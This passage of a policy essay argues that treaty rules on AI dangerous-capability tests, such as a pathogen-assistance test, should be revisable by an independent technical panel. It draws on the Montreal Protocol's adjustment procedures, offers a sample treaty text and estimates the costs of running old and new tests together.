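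The objection is weaker if most of the investment carries over from one version to the next. If 60 per cent does, each later version costs 12 instead of 30. The developer is then ahead by the end of the third version, even though each lasts only two years. This is a good reason to keep reporting formats and testing equipment stable while changing the questions. A guaranteed notice period would also help, because developers could avoid training people for a test that was about to be replaced.

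The direction of change also matters, because a developer can plan for stricter tests of a known danger more easily than for a completely different idea of what is dangerous. The parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened the limits on CFCs in 1990 and again in 1992, yet countries kept joining. Tighter limits helped companies that had invested in replacing CFCs by raising demand for their replacements. Companies that chose HCFCs, a less damaging substitute, fared worse, because the parties began to restrict those too in 1992.

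### Keeping the rule from getting weaker

The Montreal parties have also used their adjustment procedure to loosen a rule. In 2018 they permitted a few more uses of HCFCs, including the manufacture of rocket engines and some medical aerosols. The change was defensible because an expert panel had found a continuing need in niche uses, but the parties could have used the same procedure for a worse reason. Faster standard-setting can also mean less public oversight. Winn argues in *Globalization and Standards* that informal groups of technology companies often set standards faster than traditional standards bodies partly because they are less transparent and accountable.

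A treaty could allow only changes that make the rule stricter, or require a much larger majority to loosen it. This is easy to apply to a limit on tonnes of a chemical but harder to apply to an AI test, because a new test may catch some models that the old one missed and miss others that the old one caught. The restriction also makes some mistakes harder to correct, since fixing a faulty question that makes a safe model look dangerous would count as loosening.

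Another protection is to require evidence before any change. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol must follow from its scientific assessments, and OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits would let developers go further only after reaching a milestone in monitoring AI. An AI treaty could require a review whenever evaluators found a model that passed the test but gave dangerous help in a realistic trial. That requirement works only if somebody is looking for such models and is free to publish the results.

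The people who set the tests should therefore not work for the companies that take them. But this rule would exclude many of the best-informed people. Mueller and Yoo value private standards partly because developers know about new techniques long before regulators do. They suggest a compromise: a standards body would need consensus within each group of participants. If civil society groups made up 15 per cent of the members, the other 85 per cent could not simply override them.

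Independent experts also can't make governments agree. Two technical panels reviewed each country's requests for methyl bromide exemptions and made recommendations (D.C. Circuit, 2006), but the parties still deadlocked in November 2003 and had to call an extraordinary meeting.

### A testing rule before and after

Suppose 100 states have adopted this rule on the pathogen test:

> Before releasing a model, a developer must run Pathogen Test 1.0. The developer may not release a model that scores above 60 per cent. Members may amend this rule by unanimous agreement.

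A version that is easier to correct might read:

> 1. A developer may not release a model that would substantially help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen.
> 2. Before release, an independent evaluator must run the test listed in the annex. The developer must publish the test's version, the computing power allowed, the number of attempts and the score.
> 3. A technical panel chooses the test and the highest permitted score. Nobody who works for an AI developer or owns shares in one may sit on the panel.
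> 4. The panel must review the test every year. It must also begin a review within 30 days if two evaluators report that a model passed but gave substantial help in a realistic trial.
> 5. A change takes effect six months after the panel announces it, unless more than a third of members object. If any reference model that failed the old test would pass the new one, the change also needs the consent of nine-tenths of members.
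> 6. For the first year of a new test, evaluators must also run the old one and publish a conversion table. A model must pass both tests.
> 7. If the panel has neither confirmed nor replaced a test within three years, each release needs a regulator's approval even if the model passes.

Suppose evaluators discover that the test covers only textbook facts, and that a model that passed it can guide a beginner through the laboratory work. Under the original rule, a single state could keep the faulty test in place, and the developer could lawfully release the model. Under the new rule, the model breaks the first clause even before the test is replaced. If the panel begins its review after a month and takes three more months to choose a better test, the replacement takes effect ten months after the discovery unless 34 states object.

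The new rule costs more to run. If 15 developers each release two models a year and a test costs $200,000, running the old test alongside a new one for its first year adds $6 million. The protection against weakening can also make errors harder to fix. If the old test blocked eight of the reference models, one of them only because of a marking error, fixing the error would need the consent of 90 states.

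Counting each state equally might be the hardest part to negotiate, because a few countries have nearly all the leading developers. The IMO lets the owners of half the world's tonnage block an amendment, and a similar clause based on computing power would probably give the United States a veto. Under the Montreal Protocol, the majority approving an adjustment originally had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. In 1990 the parties replaced this rule with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and other countries, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text of the change. Requiring separate majorities of states with and without leading AI developers might be an acceptable compromise, but so few states have such developers that one or two refusals could still block a better test.
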